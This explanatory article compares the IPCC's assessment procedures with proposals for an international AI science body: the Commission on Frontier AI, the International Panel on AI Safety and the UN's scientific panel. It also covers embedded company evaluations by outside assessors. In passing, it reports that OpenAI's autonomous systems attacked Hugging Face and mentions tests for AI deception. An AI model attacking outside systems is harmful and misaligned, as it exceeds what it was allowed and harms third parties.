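# Proposals for an "IPCC for AI": the Commission on Frontier AI, the International Panel on AI Safety and the UN scientific panel

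## How the IPCC works and why it became a model for AI

An "IPCC for AI" is an international body in which experts would assess the research on artificial intelligence and report on it to governments. The name refers to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to do this for climate science. Three designs for an AI counterpart have appeared since 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) outlined a Commission on Frontier AI. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). The UN General Assembly created the third, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, and it is the only one of the three that exists.

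The IPCC produces scientific assessments, in which scientists review published research and set out what the field knows, what it disputes and what it does not know. It does no research of its own. Its members are countries, not the scientists who write its reports. Under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, any country in the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, and the members make all major decisions in plenary sessions. In IPCC documents, "the Panel" therefore means the governments.

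Each assessment cycle produces three large reports (Keating 2026, in a Carbon Brief Q&A). Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how societies adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. A synthesis report then combines the three.

### One assessment cycle

An IPCC report starts with an outline. The IPCC (2018) sets out the steps in procedures that governments adopted in 1999 and last amended in 2013. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers, who form its bureaus, nominate people to draft the outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then meet in plenary to decide whether to have the report and to agree its scope, schedule and budget. According to the IPCC, the scoping meeting for the Working Group I volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, the latest complete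 one, took place in Addis Ababa in May 2017. Governments approved the outline that September.

Governments that have set the questions have some stake in the answers. Tony Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments lend legitimacy to bodies they see as responsive to their priorities. But the outline that governments agree on ages while the report is being written. The Working Group I volume covers literature up to 31 January 2021, more than three years after governments had fixed its scope, a gap that climate science can tolerate.

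Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The bureau of each working group chooses from these nominees, though it may also pick experts it knows through their publications. It must seek a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. Nominations for the Sixth Assessment Report closed on 27 October 2017, and the bureaus met to select the teams at the end of January 2018. By the IPCC's count, 234 experts from 64 countries worked on the Working Group I volume (Ho and colleagues give 66 countries). Of these, 198 were lead authors of various ranks and 36 were review editors, who check that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. Some 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% were new to the IPCC.

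Governments nominate most of the candidates for IPCC authorship and elect the people who choose among them, though no government can appoint a chapter author by itself. Ho and colleagues think climate science is a large and settled enough discipline to keep political interests from tilting the results. They warn that an AI body with the same nomination rule would lack this protection.

The authors then review the literature, mainly peer-reviewed work, and write the report. The Working Group I volume draws on more than 14,000 publications, according to its preface. Authors may use unpublished material only if reviewers can obtain it and the authors can justify including it. Where scientists disagree and both sides have real support, the authors must describe both views. They must also word their findings to reflect the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees.

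Drafts go through three rounds of review. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second for at least eight weeks, and governments then comment in writing on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. For the Working Group I volume, the first round ran from 29 April to 23 June 2019. The second opened on 2 March 2020 and, after an extension, closed on 5 June, two and a half years after the authors were chosen. Governments had not yet approved any of the text. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so governments and scientists who objected can see how their objections were handled.

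### Line-by-line approval

In the last step, which is unusual, government delegates meet with the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it. The IPCC describes this as word-by-word consensus approval, according to a summary of its statement by the IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Any amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report, and the lead authors are there to check. For the synthesis report, governments approve a summary of five to ten pages in this way, then go through a longer text of 30 to 50 pages section by section. The procedures allow five to seven working days for both.

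Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they consider the whole comprehensive and balanced but have not debated each line. The report's cover must state that governments did not approve it in detail. The lead authors remain responsible for the content. Bargaining over the summary can still affect the chapters in one way, because authors may have to change them after acceptance to match the summary. They must list those changes in writing.

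A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can hardly disown it later at the climate talks, which is the procedure's main benefit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the result as a shared set of facts for negotiations, regulations and national commitments. The procedure also lets each delegation delay approval of a sentence it dislikes. Oweke observes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

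Governments probably would not sign up to this if the reports told them what to do. IPCC reports are meant to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. Authors can assess how a given path of emissions would affect temperatures, or what a carbon tax has achieved where a country tried it, but they do not say whether governments should adopt the tax. Ho and colleagues suggest the same limit for their commission.

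A cycle takes six to seven years, by Oweke's figures. The IPCC can produce a technical paper more quickly. Experts and governments review these papers, but the plenary neither accepts nor approves them. A technical paper can answer a new question, but it may draw only on material already in the IPCC's reports.

### The quarrel over the seventh report

The current cycle shows how political the plenary can be even before there are any findings to dispute. The cycle began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029, but they have never agreed when the three working group reports should appear. The dispute is over the second "global stocktake", a review of the world's progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which is due to conclude at a UN climate summit in late 2028. One group of countries wants all three reports out in time to inform the stocktake,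 while another wants at least one of them to come later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the latest plenary names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the most vocal supporters of delaying the reports on impacts and mitigation.

Countries that favour a slower schedule argue that developing countries need more time to review and approve the drafts. Bomzan (2026) sets out their case in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, which leaves less than three years for work that normally takes longer. On this view, setting the schedule to fit the stocktake politicises the science. The complaint about workload is fair, because the procedures require a lot of reading from a small ministry, but it does not hold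 for all small countries. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty", because the islands need the science to save lives.

Governments failed to agree on the timetable at six plenaries in a row. The one in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025 finished more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In October 2026, delegates of the 195 member states met in Addis Ababa and narrowed seven possible timetables to four. The last report would come out in September 2028 under the fastest and in July 2029 under the slowest. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, Reuters, 2026) reports that the meeting overran and that many delegates from the poorest countries and small island states had to leave. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without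 agreement on a timetable or a budget.

Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that governments had agreed a 2027 budget after all at an online session that month, but had put off the timetable decision to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the IPCC's announcement "misleading", since the work can go on only "under very difficult conditions". Skea had warned in April that publishing in time for the stocktake would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have already got much of what they asked for without a decision by the panel.

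The governments in this dispute are arguing about a date, and nobody has contested a scientific finding. They can do this because they set the schedule and the budget and decide by consensus. Any AI body that gives its plenary the same powers would be open to the same tactic, and a ten-month delay would matter more in a field that changes as fast as AI.

### A second model, and a first attempt

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is a similar body for biodiversity. As with the IPCC, governments help to frame the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, and a plenary of all member states sets the rules. IPBES assessments take about three years, so government approval does not by itself require a cycle of six or seven. Ho and colleagues are also interested in the conceptual framework IPBES wrote early on, which gave researchers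 from scattered fields a common vocabulary. They think research on advanced AI, which is thin and also scattered, could use a similar framework.

People look to the IPCC as a model for AI mostly because of its record. Four years after its founding, states concluded the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. According to Keating, its fifth round of reports, from 2013 and 2014, helped to inform the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. In AI, experts disagree even about whether the most advanced systems could threaten human survival. Ho and colleagues argue that some of the dangers may call for international action before they materialise, which is hard to organise without a widely accepted account of where the technology is going.

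France and Canada took up the idea five years before that paper. On 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau announced that they would seek to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The mandate followed in December 2018 at a G7 conference on AI. In May 2019 the two governments were still trying to bring in other countries, according to a French minister's remarks in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

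*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, traces the plan to the IPCC model. The resemblance was already loose when the Prime Minister of Canada published the panel's mandate. Like the IPCC, the panel was to write reports and assessments at its members' request. But industry and civil society were to take part alongside scientists and governments, and the mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". That is a policy goal, so the panel would not have been neutral about policy in the way the IPCC is meant to be. The mandate also included no procedure for reviewing drafts and gave governments no role in approving them.

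In June 2020 fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in place of a panel under that name. It had expert working groups and a supporting centre in Montréal. The launch statement, reposted by FCC Singapore, describes the partnership as the result of two years of French and Canadian work on the 2018 announcement. Ho and colleagues count the partnership's expert reports among the "early efforts" at building consensus on AI, but in 2023 they still saw room for a new commission.

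### Five design questions

Anyone who wants to adapt the IPCC to AI has to make several decisions. One is scope: whether the body covers all of AI or only frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), whether it looks at benefits as well as risks, and whether it may recommend policies. Another is who picks the experts and from whose list. A third is how text is approved, with options ranging from line-by-line agreement among governments to experts publishing on their own authority.

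The fourth is access to information, where the IPCC offers the least help. Its authors can work from published research, but limited access to data often hinders research on digital technologies. *International AI Institutions* takes this objection from Bak-Coleman and others, who wanted an IPCC-like panel with enough leverage to persuade companies to share their data. An AI panel would also have less literature to draw on. Roberts, whom the same review cites, points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC, and AI had nothing comparable.

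The fifth is speed. Kemp and others, who backed the French-Canadian plan, proposed a full assessment every three years, with quick reports on special issues in between. Ho and colleagues were less sure that such a body could keep up. They wrote that the pace of change may call for advisory panels that are "less institutionalized and politically authoritative", which would mean giving up some of the standing that the IPCC gets from its slow procedures.

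## The 2023 proposals: a Commission on Frontier AI and an International Panel on AI Safety

The two proposals of 2023 came out three months apart, and people who built AI professionally contributed to both. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), published on Google DeepMind's website on 11 July, presented the first. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. Another, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, also did contract work for OpenAI. The rest held university posts, among them Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the founders of modern deep learning.

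### One institution out of four

Ho and colleagues list eight tasks and then propose four bodies to do them. Four of the tasks concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, developing frontier systems, and widening access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. The Commission on Frontier AI would handle only consensus-building. An AI Safety Project would do the safety research, a Frontier AI Collaborative would develop and distribute systems, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would deal with the rules.

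The commission's experts could assess how AI might help poor countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, who gets the benefits of AI, and how to manage capabilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Ho and colleagues take as models the IPCC, IPBES and the panel that assesses ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol.

Ho and colleagues want this work to start before the harms appear, because experts already disagreed sharply. They cite a 2023 statement in which prominent researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a *Nature* editorial from the same year that called for an end to talk of "AI doomsday". They think the split may widen as AI affects more of life, which would make it harder for governments to act together.

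A panel may not be able to give governments an agreed account of where AI is going. A literature review can settle disputes about existing evidence, but it is less help with disputes about systems nobody has built. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that future capabilities are hard to predict and that there is little research on the risks. They therefore propose that the commission stimulate research as well as summarise it. It could hold conferences and workshops, publish research agendas, and write a conceptual framework like the one from IPBES. They also suggest that the commission could merge with the AI Safety Project, in which case it would do its own research, unlike the IPCC.

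Ho and colleagues worry about the politics as much as the science. The commission would need a buffer between its experts and the policymakers who represent their states. Ideally, its main decision-making bodies would include people from every region, while its working groups would consist mostly of scientists. If legitimacy mattered most, the commission could also copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. These suggestions conflict, because involving more governments makes a report harder to dismiss but also harder to agree on, particularly when the experts already disagree. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but do not resolve it.

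The paper also calls for experts who work "at the cutting edge of technological development". Many such people work for the companies whose products the commission would assess. The paper proposes a buffer between the experts and governments but not between the experts and their employers.

Ho and colleagues call the commission's aim "worthwhile in most circumstances", but think a commission, especially one with broad political representation, may fail to build consensus. They therefore suggest lighter advisory panels that could react faster. Their paper is a survey of options, and they do not claim that their four institutions are the best way to divide the work. They give the commission no size, budget or timetable, and do not say whether it should be a new body or part of an existing one.

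### The International Panel on AI Safety

Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) had fewer doubts in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in the Financial Times on 19 October, two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They presented the panel as something the summit could achieve. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google (PYMNTS, *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon backed a similar body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

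Eight days after the article, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out the idea in a summary with seven signatories. Besides Suleyman and Schmidt, they were:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the summary
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic
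- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy
- Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat

Three of the seven had therefore led companies that build AI.

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted IPAIS to report regularly on what models exist, what they can do, their technical specifications and risks, who is deploying them and where, and what they might be able to do in three years. The panel would also give early warning of trouble and track possible technical and political remedies, but it would not propose policy. Its scope is narrower than that of Ho and colleagues' commission, because it would leave everything except safety and security to other bodies.

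The summary sets seven design principles. The panel should include experts from around the world, be led by science, stay focused on safety and security, have no regulatory or policymaking power, and develop benchmarks that countries recognise. It should also be impartial and independent, which the summary defines in unusual ways. "Impartial" means that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property, so that all the major developers feel comfortable sharing detailed information with it. "Independent" means that it should have stable funding. Neither definition covers the risk that the panel might be too lenient with the companies it depends on, although the principle of scientific leadership calls for analysis free of "commercial bias".

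Suleyman and colleagues leave funding, international support, governance and protection from politics for further discussion. This omits most of what makes the IPCC distinctive. The summary does not say who would choose the scientists, review their drafts or be able to stop a report.

### An IPCC without governments

Scientists would staff and lead IPAIS "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and Suleyman and Schmidt write that it would work in the same way as the IPCC. Scientists do write the IPCC's reports, but governments commission them, elect the officers who choose the authors, and approve the summaries. An IPAIS without governments could publish faster, because no delegation could delay its wording or schedule. But it would not produce a text that all governments have accepted, which is the main thing they get from the IPCC's procedure. A minister who disliked a finding could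 ignore it. Broad international membership would help only a little, since a scientist from Brazil or India does not commit that country's government to anything.

A later paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) concludes that including more people wins a body political support but makes it slower and its purpose less clear, so one body cannot provide both broad support and fast, focused work. The paper recommends several complementary efforts, with the UN producing periodic reports in which member states are deeply involved. By that reasoning, IPAIS could have been useful as a quick technical service, but another body would still have had to do the political part of the IPCC's job.

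A smaller inconsistency concerns research. Suleyman and Schmidt say that staying out of primary research would protect the panel from conflicts of interest, but according to the summary, the panel would use agreed metrics and "help produce them" where none exist. Designing an AI benchmark, a set of tasks on which researchers score models, is research. It also affects commercial interests, because a new test can change which company's model ranks first.

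The two positions would be compatible if IPAIS only chose among tests that others had built, and the summary leaves direct research to national safety institutes. The IPCC also offers a precedent, since it writes the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. But a panel that helped design a benchmark would later have to judge evidence from it, a conflict of the kind Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to avoid.

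### Depending on companies for information

Access to information is a more serious problem, because AI companies publish only part of what they know. The Carnegie Endowment paper notes that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research excludes the industry's most current information.

Suleyman and Schmidt argued that companies would report to a panel they trusted and respected, and that reporting would become the norm even before any law required it. If a company withheld information, the panel would compile what was public.

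Ho and colleagues had looked at the same obstacle more closely, but for their AI Safety Project, not the commission. Outsiders with access to a model might copy its weights (the numbers it learned in training), clone it from its outputs, or work out how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues suggest matching access to the task. Researchers who design safety tests may need only to query the model, while those who study its inner workings need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

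IPAIS was never set up, so it is unknown what companies would have told it. The nearest evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when two leading developers agreed to let in outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so outsiders would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

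EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood* (Sizov 2026, in Ukrainian) adds that the team's tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues. According to Sizov, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

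These terms are more specific than anything in the IPAIS summary, which Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed. But even under these terms, IPAIS could not have fully reported models' technical specifications, as Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to, because Anthropic may redact a model's architecture.

In November METR published a redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked why parts of the report were missing. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the missing information, which was commercially sensitive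 and could help other developers go faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An international panel without legal powers would have been in much the same position as the committee, unless Anthropic had agreed to give the panel's own experts access.

OpenAI has given less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, after the company's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who worked inside OpenAI for four months. Their access was limited, but they had the right to explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded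 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concluded that the programme did not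 meet Altman's promise.

So Suleyman and Schmidt were partly right that companies would open up before the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders in and allowed them to publish. But each company negotiated its own terms, and the results will be hard to compare. If OpenAI is right that there are no standards, an international panel could usefully write some, which is probably the best argument for something like IPAIS today. Getting access for the panel's members would be harder. Both companies admitted small teams that they knew. A panel with experts from dozens of countries, some of them rivals of the United States, would raise much greater worries about copying.

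### The critics

Critics feared that the panel would exaggerate AI's dangers and serve the AI industry. Norman Lewis, a fellow at the think tank MCC Brussels, made both complaints within a week of the Financial Times article. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, Lewis (2023) agreed that politicians did not understand AI, but thought the alarm came from the experts themselves, whose warnings led to licensing rules that would protect the existing technology giants. He argued that an IPCC for AI would end the public debate and move decisions into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies".

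Lewis does not show that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted licences, and their panel would have had no power to issue them. His claim that AI was "a million miles away" from acting on its own also looks less plausible after the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint about interests is stronger, because people from the industry helped to write both 2023 proposals, and the IPAIS proposal treated protecting companies' intellectual property as impartiality. This is a reason to ask who would choose the panel's members, which the IPAIS texts do not specify. It does not make the proposals wrong, since few people outside the companies knew as much about frontier systems.

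The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, objected to the IPCC itself. It was responding to Schmidt, who had repeated the idea of an IPCC for AI at an Axios conference in the city on 28 November 2023 (Axios, 2023). In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel called an AI version a "historic mistake" and wrote that the IPCC plays up risks, plays down uncertainty and pushes scientists towards an artificial consensus.

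His colleague Jessica Melugin expanded on this for Fox News, criticising the IPCC for choosing its authors opaquely and for letting government representatives write its final reports. She also doubted that China or the European Union would treat American companies fairly on a global panel, and argued that no group of experts can gather all the knowledge scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs.

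Some of these criticisms don't apply to IPAIS. Governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries, not its chapters, and IPAIS would have excluded diplomats entirely. Melugin's point about scattered knowledge is an argument against central regulation, and a panel that only reports facts would not regulate anyone. The point applies more to forecasts, and IPAIS was to estimate when AI would reach various milestones. Schmidt's remarks on 28 November show how unstable such estimates are. He said that two years earlier, experts had thought computers would be able to set their own objectives in 20 years. By late 2023 he expected this in five to ten years, and others expected it in two to four. Broughel's worry about artificial consensus also deserves an answer, because a panel under pressure to agree might have settled on one of those numbers. The IPCC's rule that authors must describe both sides of a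 real disagreement would help, but neither IPAIS text includes it.

Schmidt argued that day that a panel was needed soon. He said that a treaty on nuclear tests took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that with AI "we don't have that kind of time". MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, also quotes him as saying that the companies' own safeguards were not strong enough and that collective efforts so far, such as the Bletchley declaration, were only a beginning. These remarks do not address the IPCC's record or the industry's influence.

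### What governments chose at Bletchley

By then Schmidt could cite the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety in early November. The governments there commissioned a report on the science of AI safety but did not create a standing panel. They put Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel, in charge of the report.

This became the International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated advisers, but the writers had the final say over the text. This arrangement resembles the lighter advisory panel that Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, had suggested in case a full commission proved too slow or too political.

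## How the UN designed and appointed its scientific panel on AI

Meanwhile, the UN, with 193 member states, was working on a broader project than the Bletchley report. In October 2023 its Secretary-General convened a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to advise on how the world should govern AI. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made a scientific panel its first recommendation.

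The advisory body gave several reasons. Policymakers faced so much information about AI that they could not tell hype from reality, which gave the big AI companies an advantage over them. Because computing is expensive, fundamental research had moved into those companies, where financial interests might steer it. Many countries also had no part in the existing discussions. Seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives that the advisory body examined, while 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

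The advisory body proposed a panel of 30 to 50 experts with an initial mandate of three to five years. Governments could nominate candidates, and experts could nominate themselves. The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and quarterly digests on how AI could help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It would issue extra reports when new risks emerged. A new AI office in the UN Secretariat and agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO would support the panel, and a steering committee would set its research agenda and review the results. The advisory body listed the IPCC among its precedents but advised against copying any of them directly. It gave governments no role in approving the panel's findings.

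States took up the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. They agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. In a single sentence on the panel, which ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces, they promised "balanced geographic representation" and assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities. They left the panel's size, the choice of members and the handling of reports to a later negotiation.

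### The negotiation of 2025

The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led that negotiation. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* gives a calendar that starts with a first consultation on 17 January 2025 and ends with a fifth draft on 17 July.

Developing countries wanted a panel close to the IPCC. In February the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc for which Oweke used to negotiate, asked for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent experts. It also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies, particularly on gaps in knowledge that affect developing countries. The co-facilitators' first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities for the establishment* (2025), had no such plenary and put a selection committee in charge of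 nominations. In March the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected the committee. It argued that a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that this requires defined roles for both states and scientists.

Richer states disagreed. Oweke writes that they "fervently opposed" any way for governments to influence the panel, while his own bloc wanted only a "tenuous link" for administrative and governance guidance. The bloc may have ended up there, but in February it had asked for much more. Both positions are understandable. A plenary can hold up a scientific body for years, as the IPCC's quarrel over its timetable shows. But a country with no frontier AI company and few AI researchers has few other ways to influence which questions the experts ask.

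The zero draft of 19 March was an attempt to give each side something. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, the Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member expert committee to run the panel, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to its work.

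Rev1, the revision of 15 May, replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40 and shifted political influence to the selection of its members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, half appointed by the Secretary-General. Governments would elect the other half through a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. No other draft came closer to what the Group of 77 had asked for, although the plenary's listed functions did not include approving reports.

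Three weeks later, Rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dated 4 June, dropped both the committee and the plenary. The Secretary-General would instead hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names to the Assembly. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a statement from the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, called this a "clear regression" towards control by states. That is only half right, because Rev2 removed an independent check on the selection but also took away states' ten seats on the appointment committee and gave the choice of names to the Secretary-General. The same statement reports that the Group of 77 could not support the draft either.

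After that the structure stayed the same and negotiators argued over individual clauses:

| | Rev2 (4 June) | Rev3 (24 June) | Rev4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Exchanges with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Most members allowed | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
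| States' nominations | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" |
| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing the Compact | Outside the resolution's focus | Outside the panel's activities | Outside the panel's activities |

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a rival design from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says the zero draft required experts to disclose their interests. Rev2 weakened this duty, and Rev3 restored it less than three weeks later.

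The exclusion of military AI became stricter with each draft of the UN resolution. In the second revision, it appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact as a whole. In the third, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth gave the clause its final form, which limits the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, not just the resolution, to the non-military domain. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this leaves the treatment of dual-use technology unclear. For example, a bank and an army could both use a model that finds flaws in software. The panel can presumably assess such a model, but it may not be able to discuss its military uses, which are one of the main reasons governments worry about it.

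On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put Rev4 under a "silence procedure", meaning it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted a different text in August, so the bargaining evidently continued. One late change restored the consideration for states' nominees. When the Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus, it said its priorities included participation in nominations and a "strong intergovernmental framework", which it did not get.

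### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its operative text takes up less than four pages and also covers the Global Dialogue.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. The criteria include expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. UN employees may not serve. The number of members of any one nationality is capped, and the same cap applies to the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must continue to disclose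 them. But a conflict of interest does not disqualify anyone, and the UN does not have to publish the disclosures.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Each year they must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", in the IPCC's phrase, and they may add short thematic briefs on single issues. They work from existing research. The co-facilitators' first outline had also included early warnings about fast-moving technologies and targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity. The final design left out both, along with the advisory body's quarterly digests, though the panel could still use a thematic brief to give a warning.

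Governments can comment on the panel's work at two kinds of meeting, but they have no vote on the text. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days, which the UN scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". The Assembly held one such briefing on 19 June 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

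The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General must provide staff "within existing resources and mandates", and states, companies, foundations and other donors may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The zero draft had named ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as the secretariat, but the final text names only a working group of UN agencies. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and donations, so states wanted to confine them to logistics and did not want the digital office to have the job alone. But three weeks after the adoption, Chatham House reported that the digital office would apparently be the secretariat and would depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms.

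The last clause lets the Assembly reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which starts in September 2027. The first members' terms run until February 2029. Governments cannot change the panel's reports, but they could change or end its mandate while those members are still in office. This power, together with donations, is probably their strongest influence over the panel.

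### What the panel lacks, and two other designs

Unlike the IPCC, the panel has no plenary of governments, and no state approves its text. It also started without rules of procedure, which the plenary sets at the IPCC and IPBES. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency", which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules and then administer them. The resolution has no provisions on outside review of drafts or disagreements among members. It also gives the panel no right to information from companies, the problem the 2023 proposals left unsolved.

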